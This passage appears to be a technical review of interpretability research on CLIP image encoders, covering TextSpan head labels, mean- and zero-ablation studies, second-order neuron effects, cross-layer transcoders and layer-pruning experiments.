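To find out what the 64 heads in blocks 20 to 23 of L/14 contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It picks the sentences that account for most of the variation in a head's output from one image to the next. For a set of sentences $\mathcal T$ and head outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on $K$ images, the quantity to maximise is

$$V(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert^2,$$

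where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ projects onto the directions of the chosen sentences. If any direction were allowed, principal component analysis would solve this exactly. Restricted to a list of sentences the problem has no closed-form solution, so TextSpan chooses one sentence at a time:

1. Record the head's contribution to the image vector for each of the $K$ images.
2. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder, and project them onto the space that the head's outputs occupy. The pool had 3,498 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote in answer to requests for general image descriptions.
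3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every image's output. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the head outputs and from all the remaining sentences.
5. Go back to step 3 until there are $m$ sentences.

Step 4 keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's outputs on four images are $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, and the candidates are "red" at $(1,0)$, "crimson" at $(0.96,0.28)$ and "striped" at $(0,1)$. The variances are 4 for "red", 3.76 for "crimson" and 1 for "striped", so "red" comes first. Removing the red direction changes the outputs to $(0,\pm1)$ and "crimson" to $(0,0.28)$, which reduces the variance for "crimson" to 0.08. "Striped" still has a variance of 1, so it comes second.

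As a side effect, every sentence after the first represents only what remains of it after the subtractions. This may be why some lists start out coherent and become less so. For example, the list for head 11 of block 23 begins with two sentences about letters and later includes "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin".

With 60 sentences per head and every other term mean-ablated, the model reached the 72.77% in the table above. That number is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it looks, because each head of L/14 works in only 64 dimensions (1,024 entries shared among 16 heads), and 60 directions cover most of that space whatever their labels. Shorter lists provide better evidence. At every length tested, from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences about specific ImageNet classes did better with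 short lists but about the same with 60, as one would expect if almost any 60 directions are enough.

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) showed that TextSpan is nearly identical to an existing signal-processing method, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. They also checked whether TextSpan only describes each head's first principal component, the direction in which the head's output varies most. For head 8 of block 22, which responds to letters, the sentences that matched the first component were almost the same as TextSpan's. For head 8 of block 20, the two lists agreed no better than chance, so one direction does not sum up what that head does.

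### What the late heads specialise in

Several heads have lists with an obvious theme. Head 1 of block 22 gets "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Head 10 of block 23 gets sentences about numbers and how many subjects there are, and head 11 of block 22 gets sentences about greys, sepia and black-and-white. Other heads, such as head 5 of block 20, get a mixture of places, letters and moods. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, respond to something missing from the sentence pool, or make sense only in combination with other heads.

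The main text lists five texture descriptions under head 12 of block 23, but the appendix lists the same five under head 0 of block 22, so anyone who reuses these labels should recompute them.

A method that uses no images gives similar labels for some heads. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, worked on the same model and the same four blocks. They applied singular value decomposition to each head's value-output matrix, which splits it into 64 pairs of an input direction and an output direction. They then expressed each output direction as a combination of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. For three heads the published examples can be set side by side:

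| Head | TextSpan, from activations | One direction in the head's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block 20, head 4 | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with a trio of friends" | "two girls", "comedy duos" |
| Block 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | "ocean beach", "southern california" |
| Block 22, head 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | "late december", "winter buds" |

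Both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, so they could share its errors. But the match makes it unlikely that the themes come from the particular images in ImageNet.

Basile and colleagues investigated the same concern by comparing each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other datasets. Heads in the early layers had nearly the same components on all the datasets, and in the late layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. The head for numbers was strongly active on the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, and the head for greys behaved very differently on a set of black-and-white sketches.

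Even an accurate label for a head may tell us little about its role in classification, which can be tested by disabling the head. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had ChatGPT name a theme for each late head from its top five TextSpan sentences. Three language models then judged how many of the five fitted the theme. In the LAION-trained L/14, disabling the heads with a perfect score cut accuracy on a dataset of photographs from 211 countries from 26.41% to 16.38%, while disabling those that scored 0 or 1 left it at 25.66%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "frog", disabling the perfect-score heads lowered accuracy by under 2 points. On pictures of pet breeds, accuracy rose slightly whichever group they disabled. Which heads matter seems to depend a good deal on the task, so a ranking from ImageNet may not hold for other images.

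Basile and colleagues found the same thing from the opposite direction, by keeping only 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP L/14 (about 19 of 384) and setting every other term to zero. Averaged over ten datasets, the full model scored 70%, a random 5% of heads scored 33%, and the 5% whose output correlated best with the full image vector scored 71%. On MNIST, the heads that did best on labelled examples reached 85%, against 54% for the whole model. So some terms in the sum help with a task and others hurt performance on it.

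The paper's method, ResiDual, learns a weight for each principal component of each term from labelled images. It raised the ten-dataset average to 92%, or 91% when applied to heads alone. This shows that the terms already contained the information, though extracting it required labelled data.

The same experiments qualify the claim that MLP layers contribute little directly. When the MLP and starting terms were set to zero and all the heads were kept, average accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, fell from 74% to 59%. Some of this loss may come from zeroing the terms' constant parts. Even so, the 1-point loss on ImageNet with mean-ablation may not apply to other datasets.

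### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to fix a known fault. Waterbirds is a test set that pastes photographs of land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP tends to go by the background, and does badly on a land bird in front of a lake. They read through the TextSpan lists by hand, marked the heads that seemed to respond to places, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. The accuracies for L/14 were:

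| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy improved only in the two groups whose background misleads the model, and hardly changed in the other two. This is what we would expect if the ablated heads supplied information about the background and little about the bird. Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. The worst group improved less for B/16 and H/14.

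As a control, they ablated 10 random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result, a worst-group accuracy of 57.7%. Taking the best of five favours the control, so the 15-point advantage of the chosen heads is, if anything, understated. But the control also shows that removing random heads can raise worst-group accuracy by as much as 10 points. Researchers who compared their result only with the intact model would count such a gain as evidence for their labels.

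Gentile and colleagues repeated the test with zeros in place of means. Removing the heads that TextSpan had labelled raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.9% to 68.0%. Removing only the directions in those heads' weights that concerned backgrounds gave 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions gave 45.1% on average. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using means, and heads with a location label also do some useful work unrelated to location. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) picks the heads by a contrastive method instead of by reading the lists by hand.

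A stricter control draws the random heads from the same blocks as the chosen ones, since ablating a random head from block 3 removes almost no direct effect. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, a study of gender bias in the same L/14. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted occupation does not depend on the person's gender and 1 when it depends on it completely. Mean-ablating four heads from blocks 21 to 23 lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Ablating four random heads from the same blocks left V at 0.381 on average over ten draws.

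Most of the effect on the doctor class came from one head in the last block. Removing it raised the share of female doctors the model recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. Ablating all four heads reduced the model's recognition of nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds for selecting heads using the same bias measure that they report, which is a weakness of the study.

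The search covered only the last four blocks because earlier heads write nearly the same vector to the class token for every image. Replacing such a vector with its mean has almost no effect, so this method would miss a head in block 10 that passes gender information to later layers.

### Encoders without a class token, and ResNets

The exact sum depends on two features of CLIP's vision transformer. Its layers only add to the residual stream, and its output is a single token from that stream. Balasubramanian and colleagues relaxed the second requirement. Their program traces the computation backwards from the output and splits it wherever the operation is linear. It handles models that average several tokens and models that merge patches partway through, such as Swin.

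CLIP models built on ResNets, an older convolutional design, do not meet the first requirement. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, explain that these networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after each residual addition, so the output is no longer a sum of layer contributions. They could split only the last convolutional layer and the attention pooling that follows it, into pairs of one neuron and one attention head. In a model with 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet, keeping the most active 20% of pairs and mean-ablating the rest reduced accuracy by about 5%. The earlier layers have no separate terms, so the last-four-layers result has no ResNet counterpart.

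SigLIP 2, part of Google's SigLIP family of image–text models, has no class token, according to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026). Instead, a learned query vector attends to the patch tokens after the last block, and an attention-pooling head turns the result into the image vector. The paper adapts heatmap methods to this design, but these methods attribute the output to patches, not layers. Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer decomposition of SigLIP or SigLIP 2.

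A layer-by-layer decomposition of the output could be built with some changes. If the pooling weights are fixed at their values from the intact run, the pooled vector is a linear function of the final patch tokens, and each patch token is a sum of contributions from the layers. The pooling head also contains a nonlinear MLP, so the MLP's output would have to be approximated or kept as a single term.

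But the result would not be comparable with CLIP's. An MLP layer that changes only patch tokens has no direct effect in CLIP but would have one in SigLIP, because SigLIP's pooling head takes its input directly from the patch tokens. Ranking SigLIP's layers by direct effect could therefore give early and middle MLP layers far more weight than the CLIP ranking does, even if the two models processed images in much the same way.

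## Tracing the MLP layers' influence through later attention

An attention head's direct effect counts everything the head copies from the patch tokens, including what the MLP layers wrote there. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every MLP term in the final sum with its mean, accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 points, but that result doesn't measure how much the MLP layers contribute to classification through the patch tokens. To measure that contribution, the same researchers traced it through the heads in their 2024 paper on neurons, mostly using OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

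### One neuron's path to the output

An MLP layer first maps each token's vector to a longer list of numbers, 3,072 of them in B/32. It passes each number through a GELU, a smooth function that keeps large positive values and pushes negative ones towards zero. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. The layer then multiplies each activation by a vector belonging to that neuron and adds everything up. Apart from a constant, its output at token $i$ is

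$$[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_i=\sum_{n}p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n},$$

where $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ of block $l$ on token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the neuron's vector.

The neuron's direct effect is $P\,p_0^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$, which involves only its activation on the class token. To get the second-order effect, recall that a head multiplies each token's vector $z_i$ by an attention weight and by the head's value-output matrix. The sum above is part of $z_i$ for every head in a later block, so we can pick out the neuron's share of what each head copies to the class token. Adding up those shares gives

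$$\phi_n^{l}(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}w^{l,n}\big).$$

- $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ measures how strongly the neuron responds to token $i$.
- $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the weight that the class token gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of the later block $l'$. The product of the two is large only where the neuron responds to a token and the head also attends to it.
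- $P\,W^{l',h}w^{l,n}$ is the path from the neuron through that head to the output. It depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same vector for every image, and it lies in the space that images and texts share.

For example, the neuron's activation might be 0.2 on the class token, 3 on a patch of cat fur and 0 on a patch of sofa, and a later head's attention weights on these tokens might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.02, 1.8 and 0, so the neuron adds 1.82 times its fixed vector to the image representation through this head. Nearly all of that comes from the fur patch, which the direct effect leaves out.

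Gandelsman and colleagues' version also includes the layer normalisations along the path, as rescalings. They list as limitations that it leaves out how a neuron can change where later heads attend, through the queries and keys from which a head computes its weights, and how it can change the activations of neurons in later MLP layers.

### Ablating second-order effects in ViT-B/32

They computed the mean of each neuron's second-order effect, $\phi_n^l$, over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Then, one MLP layer at a time, they replaced the effects of all the layer's neurons with these means, left the rest of the final sum unchanged, and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set.

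Accuracy fell most for the MLP layers of blocks 8 to 10. These layers, which have the largest second-order effects, come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects in the same model, those of blocks 9 to 11. The pattern also held on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. In an L/14 trained on LAION, the largest drop was smaller and the losses were spread over more blocks. The MLP layer of block 11 has no attention layer after it, so its second-order effect is zero by definition.

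The small effects of the early MLP layers are harder to interpret. If a neuron in block 3 detects fur and a neuron in block 8 depends on that signal to detect cats, the path runs through two MLP layers. The formula then counts whatever reaches the output as block 8's effect. An early block with a small second-order effect, like one with a small direct effect, can therefore still have a large total effect.

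For block 9, they also measured the total effect by replacing each neuron's activation on each token with its mean and letting the later layers recompute.

| What they replaced in the MLP layer of block 9 | Accuracy | Variance along the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Activations, with later layers recomputing | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in a neuron's effect lies along a single direction. The paper plots the intact model's accuracy but doesn't give the number. OpenAI's evaluation put it at about 63%. Relative to that baseline, the second-order ablation lowers accuracy by roughly 33 points and the total ablation by roughly 11. Different text templates would shift these figures a little.

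### Self-repair and other reasons for the gap

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which the later layers make up for much of what they lose when block 9's MLP output becomes uninformative. The explanation is plausible, since McGrath and colleagues had already measured this kind of compensation in a language model. Because the ablation covers the whole layer, any compensation must come from other layers, not from other neurons in block 9 that encode the same concept. The second-order ablation freezes the later layers, so it measures what the neurons contribute in the intact model.

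But the two ablations also differ in what they remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the top patch and 0 on the bottom patch in every image. A later head gives the top patch a weight of 0.9 in cat photographs and 0.1 in dog photographs. Replacing each patch's activation with its mean across images changes nothing, because the activations never varied. The second-order effect does vary, from 0.9 times the fixed vector for cats to 0.1 times it for dogs, so replacing it with its mean removes the difference between them. The second-order ablation then does damage where the total ablation does none, even though no later layer has repaired anything.

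How much this matters in CLIP depends on how much a neuron's average activation varies between tokens. Attention weights sum to one, so if the average were the same on every token, the averaged activations would pass through the head as a constant and this difference would disappear. The class token's average is the most likely to differ, since the class token plays a different role from the patches.

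The total ablation also recomputes the later layer normalisations, and a smaller divisor can be mistaken for compensation by later layers, as it can in language models. Compensation also doesn't require a backup mechanism, since later layers may just stop counteracting block 9's contribution.

Block 9 may also help in ways the second-order formula omits, by changing where later heads attend or by providing input to later neurons. The total ablation would remove that help and lose accuracy as a result, while the second-order ablation would leave it in place. The 52.3% is therefore the net result of the model's repair and any such loss, so the 22.7-point gap does not measure the repair alone.

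One could separate the causes by moving from one ablation to the other in steps:

1. Replace the activations with their means, but keep the attention weights, the normalisations and the other layers' outputs from the intact run. Any accuracy above 29.6% then comes from the information in the attention weights.
2. Let the normalisations along the path recompute.
3. Let the attention weights recompute.
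4. Let everything else recompute, which gives the total ablation and its 52.3%.

The paper reports only the two ends. Compute time is an obstacle for larger models, since the layer-by-layer second-order ablation of L/14 took five days on one A100 GPU.

### Few images and roughly one direction per neuron

Gandelsman and colleagues tested how many images each neuron matters for by replacing its second-order effect with the mean on some images and leaving it intact on the others. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept the effect only on the images where it was largest, but it dropped significantly when they replaced the effect on just the 100 images where it was largest. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

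They also looked at the neurons active on a given image, counting a neuron as active when its effect is above the 98th percentile. In block 9, their example images each had between 29 and 59 active neurons. These counts are less informative than they look, because the threshold sets the average at about 61 of the 3,072 neurons per image.

As for direction, the formula already limits how much a neuron's effect can vary. A neuron in block 9 reaches the output through the 12 heads of block 10 and the 12 heads of block 11, and each head has one fixed vector for it. Apart from the normalisations, its effect is always some mixture of those 24 vectors. The experiment tested whether one direction could stand in for the mixture. For each neuron they took the first principal component $r_n^l$ of its largest effects and replaced the effect with

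$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l,$$

where $x_n^l(I)$ is a single number per image and $b_n^l$ is the mean effect. Accuracy dropped negligibly, whichever layer they did this to.

Yet in block 9 the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance. Both results can hold if the remaining variation is mostly small, cancels out across thousands of neurons, or separates few classes. "Roughly one direction" thus describes what ImageNet classification needs, and a task with finer distinctions might need the other directions.

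In CLIP's ResNet versions, one direction per neuron does not quite preserve the model's full accuracy. Bu and Gandelsman approximated the contributions of the neurons in the last convolutional block in the same way, in a model with 70.7% accuracy. One direction per neuron gave 66.9%, and four gave 70.0%. One direction for each pair of a neuron and an attention head gave the full 70.7%. This is expected because a neuron's contribution through a single head is a number times a fixed vector. The accuracy lost with one direction per neuron must come from different heads mapping the same neuron's contribution to different directions.

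Since $r_n^l$ lies in the same space as the text vectors, it can be written as a weighted sum of a few of them. The decomposition approached the original accuracy with 128 descriptions per neuron. Many neurons were polysemantic, responding to several concepts. For example, the descriptions of neuron 2914 in block 9 include a stretch limousine, a yacht and a cabriolet, and the images on which it has the largest effects show both cars and boats.

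No single neuron stands for a class. A photograph of a yacht activates a few dozen neurons, most of which also respond to other things, and the image is presumably classified as a yacht because "yacht" is what their directions have in common. But when the researchers added up the descriptions of an image's active neurons, the top word came from only one or two neurons, which fits this explanation poorly. They don't reconcile this result with their argument that many neurons encode the same concept.

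To test whether the descriptions matter to the model's decisions, the researchers used them to fool it. To make images of dogs that CLIP would mistake for deer, they selected 100 neurons from blocks 8 to 10 whose directions best separated the two classes. They collected the words associated with the wrong class in those neurons' descriptions, had a language model write captions combining those words with "dog", and gave the captions to an image generator. On average, 22.7 of 100 images fooled the classifier, compared with 0.3 for random neurons and 6.3 for descriptions based on total effects. Success rates for four other class pairs were lower, between 5.3 and 8.0, but still beat every baseline. The captions could mislead CLIP only if the neurons' directions reflected something true about how the model scores classes.

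The neurons' activations also show where the object is in the image. Averaging the patch activations of the 200 neurons in blocks 8 to 10 most aligned with a class name gave a heatmap that labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 76.5% for heatmaps from direct effects on the same benchmark. The late MLP layers therefore respond to the object at the patches that contain it, before the last attention heads collect that information.

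### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Another way to study the MLP layers is to train a more readable substitute for them. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output through a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder lets the features of every block up to and including block $j$ help predict the MLP output of block $j$:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j},$$

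where $z_i$ holds the features computed from the input to the MLP layer of block $i$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$ is a learned matrix that converts them into a contribution to block $j$. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* trained these on frozen CLIP B/32 and B/16 models, with 16 times as many features as a token has entries.

As described earlier, substitutes worked everywhere except at the patch tokens of early blocks. The accuracies for B/32 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, come from the version that keeps at most 128 active features per token. The intact model scores 80.42%.

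| MLP layers replaced | At the class token only | At the patch tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0–11 | 80.86% | 68.74% |
| Blocks 3–11 | 80.78% | 75.26% |
| Blocks 5–11 | 80.86% | 79.10% |
| Blocks 7–11 | 80.72% | 80.18% |
| Block 11 | 80.54% | 80.42% |

The bottom right cell equals the intact accuracy because no later layer uses the last block's patch tokens. Errors at patch tokens in earlier blocks can affect the output only through attention. The 11.68 points lost in the top row therefore show that accurate MLP outputs at the patches matter, and that their errors reach the output through later attention.

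Replacing the early layers hurts classification more, but less accurate substitutes don't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100 with the same model, the transcoder explained at least 96% of the variance in the output of block 0 and only about 86% around blocks 7 to 9. But replacing blocks 7 to 11 barely lowered accuracy, while extending the range back to block 0 lowered it by over 11 points. Errors that start early pass through more layers and probably grow as they do.

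The class-token column needs more caution, because a good substitute preserves what a layer does and so can't show whether the model needs that layer. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many predictions change. In a test on CIFAR-100, replacing every MLP layer at the class token changed accuracy by 0.07 points but changed the predicted class for 10.4% of images.

### Dropping one source layer

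The researchers also ranked source blocks, separately for each image, by how much each contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of block 11. A block's score is the dot product of its contribution with the whole reconstruction, divided by the reconstruction's squared length, so the scores of all the blocks sum to one. The researchers then removed the top-ranked block and ran the model to its output.

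On ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 80.54% with the full reconstruction to 74.94%. Keeping only the four highest-ranked blocks gave 80.56%. The fall was smaller on CIFAR-100 (61.31% to 59.68%) and COCO (43.26% to 42.98%).

The result seems to conflict with the small direct effects of MLP layers. Block 11 is the last block, so its MLP layer can affect the output only directly. Removing part of that layer lowered accuracy by 5.6 points here, a larger drop than Gandelsman and colleagues found in any of their three models when they replaced the direct effects of all the MLP layers with their means.

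The most likely explanation is that the transcoder study dropped the contribution, which is the same as setting it to zero. Suppose an MLP layer raises the score of "cat" relative to "dog" by 0.05 on every image, and the rest of the model contributes −0.02 to that difference on a cat photograph and −0.08 on a dog photograph. The totals are +0.03 and −0.03, so the model classifies both correctly. Replacing the MLP term with its mean changes nothing. Dropping it makes the model label the cat photograph "dog", even though the term carries no information about either image. The MLP layers' direct effects in CLIP are close to constant, so this kind of accuracy loss is expected.

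The pattern was similar on COCO, where dropping the top block lowered accuracy by only 0.28 points, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's class probabilities rose from 0.010 to 0.162. Removing a mostly constant vector can cause a large shift in scores with little loss of accuracy.

Ranking the blocks separately for each image may add to the damage. If the top block differs between images, the experiment subtracts different vectors from different images, which disturbs their scores even if every contribution is constant. Some contributions oppose the rest of the reconstruction, so removing one part can leave an imbalance that removing the whole MLP output would not. The two studies also used different test sets and, at least in part, different models.

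Replacing the top block's contribution with its mean over many images would settle most of this question. If accuracy stayed near 80.5%, the 5.6-point drop would come from removing the constant part of that contribution. If accuracy still fell to about 75%, the last MLP layer would be adding image-specific information that did not show up in the mean-ablation of LAION-trained models. The study does not report this control.

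The scores also describe the transcoder more directly than they describe CLIP. The real MLP layer of block 11 reads only the residual stream at its own input, whereas the transcoder can draw on features from any earlier block. If information persists in the stream, the transcoder can get it from several of those blocks. The transcoder also processes each token separately, so it can't trace how a patch's information reaches the class token. The paper leaves adding attention heads to future work.

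## Removing layers from the running network

The simplest way to measure a layer's total effect is to skip it while the model runs. Unlike the second-order ablation, this test captures the layer's effects along every path, including those through other MLP layers.

### Why the network still runs

Skipping an attention layer turns the first of the two update equations into $\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l}$, and skipping the whole block gives $Z^{l+1}=Z^{l}$. The next block receives the same running sum, minus one or two terms. The vectors have the right number of entries, and those entries still mean roughly what they meant in training. In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer would give the next one a kind of vector it was not trained on.

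Veit and colleagues deleted layers from image networks in 2016, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. Unlike convolutional networks without residual connections, ResNets, which have them, tolerated the deletions, even when trained without stochastic depth, a method that drops layers at random. They did not tolerate losing the first layer, and the 2023 paper found the same in a language model.

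*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) extended the test to vision transformers. It removed single blocks from trained models, then several random blocks at once, always keeping the first. Removing attention layers reduced performance more than removing MLP layers. Models pre-trained on larger datasets were less robust to the removals, perhaps because they used more of their capacity.

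The 2021 paper also compared the tokens' vectors between every pair of blocks. Averaged over all tokens, the vectors changed only slightly in the later blocks, but the class token's vector kept changing throughout the network. A measure that averages over tokens can therefore make a late block seem to do little when it is still changing the one token that CLIP uses.

### Choosing layers by cosine similarity

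Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, use such an average to decide which layers to remove. In the notation used here, their scores are

$$S_{\text{attn}}^{l}=1-\overline{\cos}(Z^{l},\hat Z^{l}),\qquad S_{\text{MLP}}^{l}=1-\overline{\cos}(\hat Z^{l},Z^{l+1}),\qquad S_{\text{block}}^{l}=1-\overline{\cos}(Z^{l},Z^{l+1}),$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after the layer, averaged over all tokens and over 512 unlabelled images. A score near zero means that the layer hardly changes the direction of the vectors. They compute the scores once, on the intact model, and remove the $n$ lowest-scoring layers in one of four ways:

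- Block Drop ranks whole blocks and removes both layers of each chosen block.
- Attention Drop ranks and removes attention layers only.
- MLP Drop does the same for MLP layers.
- Joint Layer Drop puts attention and MLP layers into one ranking and removes the lowest, whatever their type.

The class token counts for little in these scores. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so a layer that turned the class token by 90 degrees and left the 196 patch tokens unchanged would score 1/197, or about 0.005. That is lower than the score of any layer in Viespoli and Nanni's ViT-Base, so this layer would rank first for removal.

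They then measured accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with each model's original classifier and no retraining. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same 12-block architecture, but their makers trained them differently. DINOv2-Giant has 40 blocks. These are the accuracies under Block Drop, in per cent:

| Blocks removed | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.32 | 81.81 | 86.53 |
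| 1 | 73.22 | 81.37 | |
| 2 | 59.61 | 79.19 | 86.52 |
| 3 | 36.94 | 77.45 | |
| 4 | 3.25 | 72.16 | 86.46 |
| 5 | | 67.77 | |
| 6 | | 38.52 | |
| 8 | | | 85.67 |
| 12 | | | 81.08 |
| 16 | | | 65.07 |

ViT-Base loses 7 points with one block removed and is nearly useless with four removed. DeiT-Base tolerates about twice as many removals before it collapses, so architecture alone does not determine how many blocks a model can lose. However, the two models lost different blocks. Based on the similarities in the study's appendix, ViT-Base lost blocks 8, 7, 6 and 9, in that order, which left one wide gap in the middle. DeiT-Base lost blocks 2, 3, 9 and 11, so most of its gaps were narrow.

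The ranking also depends on the images used to compute it. The calibration images came from Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide. When Viespoli and Nanni ranked ViT-Base's blocks on 500 ordinary ImageNet images instead, accuracy with two blocks removed rose from 59.61% to 66.58%.

Much of ViT-Base's loss in accuracy may come from a mismatch between the altered vectors and the fixed classifier. In another experiment, the researchers froze the pruned model and trained a new linear classifier for each of 12 other datasets. With the same four blocks removed, average accuracy was 77.29%, compared with 79.31% for the full model. These datasets are easier than ImageNet, with at most 44 classes, but a model that scored 3% on ImageNet evidently still produced usable vectors. Zero-shot CLIP is more like the first experiment than the second, because its text vectors act as a fixed classifier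 that is not retrained after the ablation.

To test whether the similarity ranking matters, a control experiment removed the same number of layers at random, three times per configuration, again with new classifiers. On ViT-Base, removing four blocks by similarity lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for four random blocks. On DINOv2-Giant, the difference between ranked and random removal was not statistically significant. Its blocks all have a similarity of at least 0.93, so the ranking barely distinguishes between them.

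### Why losing whole blocks can hurt less

DINOv2-Giant keeps 98.4% of its original accuracy when Block Drop removes ten blocks, but only 83.7% without ten attention layers and 89.5% without ten MLP layers. Its ImageNet accuracy in these cases is about 85%, 72% and 77%, respectively. Viespoli and Nanni call this counterintuitive because Block Drop removes twice as many layers.

The appendix makes this result much less surprising. Ranking the similarities it lists shows that the ten blocks were 2 to 10 and 38, while the ten attention layers and the ten MLP layers all came from blocks 30 to 39. The experiment therefore compared mostly early blocks with late attention and MLP layers. Losing late attention does a lot of damage to a model like this one. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that DINOv2, like CLIP, quickly collapses without the direct contributions of its last few layers.

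The similarities also suggest why the two rankings led to such different depths. In block 6 of DINOv2-Giant, the similarity between input and output is 0.478 for the attention layer, 0.448 for the MLP layer and 0.984 for the whole block. Each layer changes the vectors a great deal, but the two changes nearly cancel. For example, a token might start at $(1,0)$. If the attention layer adds $(0,1.8)$ and the MLP layer then adds $(0,-1.6)$, the token leaves the block at $(1,0.2)$. The similarities are then 0.49 for the attention layer, 0.65 for the MLP layer and 0.98 for the block.

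Skipping this whole block changes little, but skipping only its attention layer could do far more harm, because the MLP layer was trained on input that included the attention layer's output. If the MLP layer still added $(0,-1.6)$, the token would end at $(1,-1.6)$, whose similarity to the correct result is only 0.35. In practice the MLP layer would compute a different update from its new input, but that update might not be correct.

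Removing only the attention layers, or only the MLP layers, of blocks 2 to 10 and 38 would help distinguish between cancellation and depth as explanations. Viespoli and Nanni do not report this experiment, and without it their result is weak evidence that whole blocks are safer to remove than single layers at the same depth.

### Replacing one block at a time in CLIP

The closest published experiment on CLIP replaces blocks instead of deleting them. *TOAST* (Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) uses least squares to fit a matrix $T$ that maps the tokens entering a block to the tokens leaving it, then replaces the block with $T$. The same $T$ is applied to every token, so a replaced block can no longer move information between tokens.

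They tried this on the LAION-trained CLIP B/16, fitting each map on 3,000 training images and leaving the text encoder alone. These are the zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet, from a baseline of 70.21%:

| Block replaced | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.93% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 64.20% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 66.35% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 64.65% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 64.86% | 5.4 |
| 6 | 58.05% | 12.2 |
| 7 | 61.56% | 8.7 |
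| 8 | 58.53% | 11.7 |
| 9 | 52.32% | 17.9 |
| 10 | 59.21% | 11.0 |
| 11 | 22.64% | 47.6 |

Replacing the last block causes an unusually large drop in accuracy, as the direct effects suggest. Its attention layer copies information from the patches into the class token, which a map that treats each token separately cannot do, and no later block can compensate. Cannistraci and colleagues conclude that the later layers capture critical information that earlier ones cannot replicate. But part of the drop may come from how $T$ was fitted. If the 196 patch tokens dominate the squared error, $T$ mostly reproduces patch vectors that CLIP never uses after block 11. Fitting a separate map for the class token would test this.

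The early blocks matter more here than you would expect from the small direct effects that Gandelsman and colleagues measured. Replacing any one of blocks 1 to 7 lowers accuracy by between 3.9 and 12.3 points, and replacing block 1 lowers it more than replacing block 10. As in the transcoder experiments, the early blocks must contribute mostly through their effect on later layers.

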